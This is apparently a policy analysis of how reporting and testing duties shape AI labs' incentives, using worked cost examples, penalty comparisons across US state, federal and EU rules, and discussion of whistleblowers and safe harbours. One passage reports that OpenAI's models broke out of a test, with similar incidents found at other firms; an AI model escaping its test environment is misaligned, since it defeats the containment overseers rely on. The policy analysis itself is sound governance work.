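Suppose a hacking test costs the illustrative lab $1 million and is worth $6 million to it, because the results help staff to improve the safeguards and reassure cautious customers. The test has a 20% chance of producing a reportable result, and a report would cost the lab $50 million in delay and scrutiny. On average, testing is worth:

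6 − 1 − (0.2 × 50) = −$5 million

A lab that cares only about money and honestly reports whatever it finds will therefore not test. If a report cost $20 million instead, testing would be worth $1 million. Testing breaks even when a report costs $25 million.

| Chance of a reportable result | Cost of a report | Average value of testing to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $50 million | −$5 million |
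| 20% | $20 million | +$1 million |
| 5% | $50 million | +$2.5 million |
| 50% | $50 million | −$20 million |

The last two rows matter most for timing. Early in pre-training, when a dangerous result is unlikely, the lab has little to lose by testing and will readily do it. By the end of post-training, the chance of a dangerous result may be 50%, and testing loses the lab $20 million on average. So a duty to report discoveries without a duty to test discourages testing most when the model is most likely to be dangerous.

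The government could instead require the test. Skipping it saves the lab $5 million, so if officials have a 25% chance of catching the lab, the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter skipping. If the test has a 50% chance of producing a reportable result, the penalty would have to exceed $80 million.

A lab could also run the test and hide a bad result. Reporting the result would cost it $50 million, and hiding it would carry a 25% chance of a penalty, so only a penalty above $200 million would deter the lab.

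Raising the penalty for hiding results can backfire if testing remains optional. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) presents a model in which stricter enforcement makes firms less selective about what they report but also leads them to search for less information. The best policy may therefore tolerate some concealment. In the example, a lab that could hide a bad result without risk would gain $5 million by testing. If officials were certain to uncover hidden results, the lab wouldn't test, and nobody would know about the danger. It would be better to require testing as well as reporting, and to enforce both.

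### Are the penalties large enough?

None of the three American measures below comes close to the $20 million penalty that the example requires for skipping a test.

| Measure | Maximum penalty | Is skipping a test a violation? | Average cost of skipping, at 25% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Only if the lab's own framework promised the test | $0.25 million |
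| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation | Probably the same as in California | $0.25 million |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | $2 million per violation, for each day it continues | No | Nothing |

The New York figure comes from The Paypers. Better detection wouldn't solve the problem in either state, because even a lab that was certain to get caught would pay $1 million to save $5 million. A state could come closer to deterring this by treating each missing test as a separate violation, but the fines would exceed the savings only if the lab skipped a lot of tests.

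The AI Incident Reporting Act, Moran's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, is much tougher on a lab that hides a result. If the illustrative lab concealed its day-120 finding, its report would be 93 days late by the time of release, and the maximum penalty would be $186 million. With a 25% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $46.5 million, slightly less than the $50 million cost of reporting. A week after release, it would equal that cost. The bill's maximum penalty is therefore about large enough to deter a lab from hiding a result, but the bill doesn't require labs to test. Dahm and colleagues' model suggests that penalizing concealment without requiring tests would push a lab towards not testing.

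Actual penalties may also be far below the maximum. DuPont paid less than 6% of the maximum for withholding its study of PFOA, and at that rate a lab facing a maximum of $186 million would pay about $11 million. Moran's bill requires the Secretary of Commerce to consider the lab's culpability and any good-faith effort to comply, which is fair but makes the full amount less likely.

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million. But labs also worry about bad publicity and lost government contracts, either of which could easily cost a large lab more than $1 million, so the state penalties may work better than their dollar amounts suggest.

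### How labs could get around each trigger

The table separates behaviour that people have observed at AI labs from behaviour that follows only from the incentives.

| Trigger | Likely distortion | Evidence from AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Low compute estimates, split runs | Predicted |
| Set points | Rushed tests | Documented at Anthropic under its own policy |
| Set points | Undemanding tests, or capability gains timed to follow a test | Predicted |
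| Discovery | Incidents that nobody looked for, slow reports | Documented, though a reporting duty may not have been the cause |
| Discovery | Weak or late capability tests | Predicted |
| Internal use | Describing real work as research or testing | Predicted |
| Release | Long internal use, unreported shelved models | Both documented, but evasion as the motive is only predicted |

If labs must report at the start of training, they could avoid reporting mainly by keeping their compute estimates low. The EU accepts estimates that are up to 30% too low, so a lab planning a run of 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could report 9.8 × 10²⁴ and stay below the threshold. A lab could also train a large model purely for research and use its outputs to train a smaller product, since the larger model's compute doesn't count towards the product's total. These methods would mostly help labs near the threshold. The illustrative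 lab, at a hundred times the EU threshold, would have to lie about its compute to avoid reporting.

Fixed test dates allow a different kind of manipulation. If the illustrative lab has to test on day 130, it could give the model better tools on day 131, and officials might not see the improvement until day 160. Officials could make this harder by also calling for a few tests at short notice. These tests would be less convenient for the lab and, if the notice was too short, would reduce the quality of elicitation. Anthropic's late tests in 2024 showed that a deadline can put pressure on elicitation.

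Labs may also choose tests that give officials little information. *Test Design*, an economic analysis of certification, finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate a market where sellers choose what information to provide, and that a public authority could improve the outcome by raising the standard. The EU code lets labs choose their own light tests and trigger points, as long as they justify them. The AI Office should therefore look closely at the justification for an easy test, especially if the model always passes.

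The best evidence about how companies discover incidents comes from the summer of 2026. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke out of a test, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that had "not been previously discovered or disclosed". Companies evidently found more once they had a reason to look. GovAI adds that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules.

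That doesn't prove that reporting duties discouraged the companies from looking. The incidents may have fallen outside the rules, and a busy lab can fail to check its logs without any legal motive. There is more direct evidence of such an effect in the chemical industry, where companies told the EPA that high penalties deterred them from auditing their old files. Their explanation fits the theory, though they had an interest in giving it.

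Slow reporting after discovery is easier to document. OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia about the Medicare breach. Fischer and Presta write that companies still decide for themselves how, when and what to report after a breakout. Slow reporting under a capability rule is a prediction, but it wouldn't require anyone to lie. A manager could ask for one more confirmation, or a lawyer could advise staff to discuss results only in meetings.

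An internal-use trigger would give labs a reason to describe useful work as an experiment. Under a release trigger, a lab could avoid reporting by delaying release, but it would lose sales each day it waited. Suppose release would bring in $40 million in profit but require a report that costs $50 million. The lab would do better to keep the model for its own research, where it might be even more valuable. Labs already use models internally for weeks or months before release for ordinary reasons, so an official couldn't easily tell when a lab was avoiding a report.

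The federal system for testing models before release does little to correct this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the system has no process for companies to publicly disclose real-world incidents that models cause before release. A company can therefore keep such an incident from the public unless a victim or researcher reveals it.

### Required tests and outside evaluators

A missing test is much easier to detect than a hidden result, because an inspector with a list of the required tests can check whether the lab ran each one. If this raised the chance of detection to 90%, the penalty needed in the worked example would fall from $20 million to about $5.6 million. A daily fine of $2 million, like the one in Moran's bill, would exceed that lower amount on the third day.

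Required tests can become outdated or miss the real danger. A lab could also follow the instructions exactly while bringing out as little of the model's ability as possible. A rule could reduce both problems by setting the dates and the risks to cover but letting the lab propose the method. The lab would then have to show that its test would have found the capability if the model had it, which it could do by running the test on an older model with a known level of ability.

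Outside evaluators can check that work, and they have no launch of their own to delay if they find something. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. It concludes that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. The White House accord also calls for independent audits, but within what Duball calls a "self-regulatory framework".

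Evaluators who depend on the lab for payment and access may hesitate to upset it. They also add security risks, since more people know about the model's weaknesses. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) shows that tests by a regulator can crowd out tests by a firm's rivals and may even lead firms to put less effort into complying. This crowding out matters little before release, because rivals can't access an unreleased model. After release, it is a reason for officials to keep accepting evidence from competitors and independent researchers.

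Government testers also need to be independent. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be an independent division. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. A lab that fears political use of its test results will be less candid, and one with friends in the White House may hope for lenient treatment.

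### Protecting employees who speak up

Employees can make detection more likely without an inspector on site. They also see things that leave little trace in the records, such as a manager cancelling a test because the last checkpoint did worryingly well. If whistleblowers raised the chance of catching a skipped test from 25% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter skipping one would fall from $20 million to $10 million. With the same increase for hidden results, the penalty needed to deter hiding one would fall from $200 million to $100 million.

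SB 53 prohibits labs from retaliating against certain employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the problem. The warning must concern a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for warnings. But the protection against retaliation covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who notices the model's hacking ability while debugging software might not qualify.

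An employee can report a skipped test as a violation if the lab's framework promised that test, but an employee who reports the day-120 result would have to argue that a model only testers can use already poses a specific and substantial danger. A federal capability rule should therefore protect anyone, including contractors, who reasonably believes that the lab has a reportable result or has avoided a required test.

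Moran's bill has no whistleblower clause. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let members of the public, including lab employees, use its confidential incident channel, but nothing in the bill would stop a lab from firing an employee who used it.

Whistleblower protection has drawbacks. Some complaints will be mistaken, and an employee may disclose technical secrets that aren't needed to explain the danger. Labs might also respond by restricting test results to a few trusted people, which would make it harder for other staff to notice mistakes. Sending reports to a secure government office would limit leaks, and an auditor could check whether a lab has become unusually secretive about its safety results.

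### Safe harbours

A safe harbour makes testing more attractive by lowering the cost of a report. If $30 million of the $50 million comes from lawsuits and penalties and the other $20 million from delay, full legal protection would cut the cost to $20 million and make testing worthwhile. If delay accounted for $40 million, the same protection would only cut the cost to $40 million, and testing would still lose $3 million on average.

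The safe harbour in Moran's bill is broad. It would bar courts and regulators from using a report against the lab, and stop the lab's opponents from demanding the report in a lawsuit. It would also protect communications and materials the lab created solely to prepare the report. The same limits would apply to agencies that received the information from the Commerce Department.

The lab would remain liable if someone could prove the case from independent evidence. Without this exception, a lab could avoid liability for damaging facts by putting them in a report. The logs of the day-120 test exist whether or not the lab reports, so they probably wouldn't count as material created solely for the report. A victim could still use the logs, though without the report they might not know the logs exist.

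The ban on using reports "to regulate" may go too far. If a report showed that a lab's monitoring was weak, the government could act to prevent a specific danger, but the lab might argue that the ban ruled out a permanent monitoring requirement. Congress could narrow the ban to cover only penalties for past conduct. It could also protect only labs that ran their required tests and reported on time, so that a lab couldn't ignore a danger for months and then claim protection once a journalist asked about it.

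The Trump administration has moved between threats and promises of leniency. In mid-October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the administration's embrace of legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. At a private meeting on 12 November, officials from the White House task force on AI advised federal agencies to do nearly the opposite. The most detailed account of the meeting comes from an unnamed official quoted by the Chinese financial site JRJ.

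According to that official, the task force told agencies that their standards for taking action over cyber incidents might be outdated and could deter companies from sharing important information. It urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months. Emergent calls this a "liability safe harbor", but EconoTimes, citing Reuters, says that members discussed possible approaches and had not adopted a rule or new legal protection.

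A lab would be unwise to rely on this advice. It doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and it is unclear from the accounts whether an agency could wait 12 months and then penalise a lab for something it had reported. The advice also concerned security incidents, so it may not cover a finding that a model is capable of an attack. If the lab's lawyers think there is a 50% chance that the protection will hold, the expected legal cost falls from $30 million to $15 million. That brings the total expected cost of a report down to $35 million, and the lab still loses an average of $2 million by testing.

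Three weeks later, the Justice Department took a firmer position. In a memo on 3 December, it wrote that it would "investigate and prosecute" misconduct involving AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). It also said that companies should have rigorous internal controls to detect and fix problems quickly. That gives labs a reason to look for problems, because a company that chose not to look will have difficulty justifying that choice to prosecutors.

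An older safe harbour, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, is due to expire on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes. It gives companies some protection from liability when they share information about cyber threats with one another or the government. The Act would probably protect a lab that shared a software flaw its model had found, but it is much less clear that it covers a report on how good the model is at finding flaws. If Congress lets the Act lapse, labs may hesitate to share even the flaws.

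### Races and rivals

Reporting rules also affect how labs compete. A discovery rule puts a careful lab at a disadvantage, because a lab that tests thoroughly finds more, reports more and may face more delay than a rival that tests badly. That disadvantage mostly disappears if every frontier lab has to run comparable tests at the same stages. A waiting period also does less harm to a lab's business when its rivals have to wait at the same stage, because customers have fewer alternatives in the meantime.

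In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that requiring labs to report safety evaluations could discourage them from speeding up development at the expense of safety. Outside scrutiny would press the least cautious labs to adopt other labs' better practices. This is plausible, but it depends on someone acting on the reports. If officials ignore them, a reckless lab can report alarming results without consequence.

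Early reports could also speed up a race between labs if rivals learn what is in them. Suppose one lab finds that a new training method has doubled its model's success rate on long hacking tasks. A competitor that hears this learns that the improvement is possible and roughly how large it is, and may redirect its research on that basis alone. A lab might also shorten its own tests if it hears that a rival has started an enormous training run. Detailed reports on training methods are therefore riskier to share than a warning that a certain kind of attack has become easier.

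Kolt and colleagues would give commercially sensitive details, such as the design of current and upcoming runs, only to governments. Participating labs and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Labs would have to contribute information to receive it from other labs, which rewards participation and prevents free-riding. Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories overlap, since an alignment technique can both reduce risk and make a model more useful.

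Under this scheme, rival labs could learn about the day-120 finding a hundred days before release. It would be safer to tell rivals only what they need to check their own models or protect their systems, and to give the full result to the government. Officials could share the rest once the model is public. The government would also need to keep the information secure. Kolt and colleagues list information security among the qualities a government recipient must have, along with technical competence, the capacity to act and independence.

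Direct exchanges between labs raise a separate legal problem, because antitrust law restricts cooperation among competitors. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to ensure that the law doesn't deter legitimate work on security risks. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller) argues that labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Labs avoid much of this dispute if each reports confidentially to a government agency, which then decides what the others need to know.
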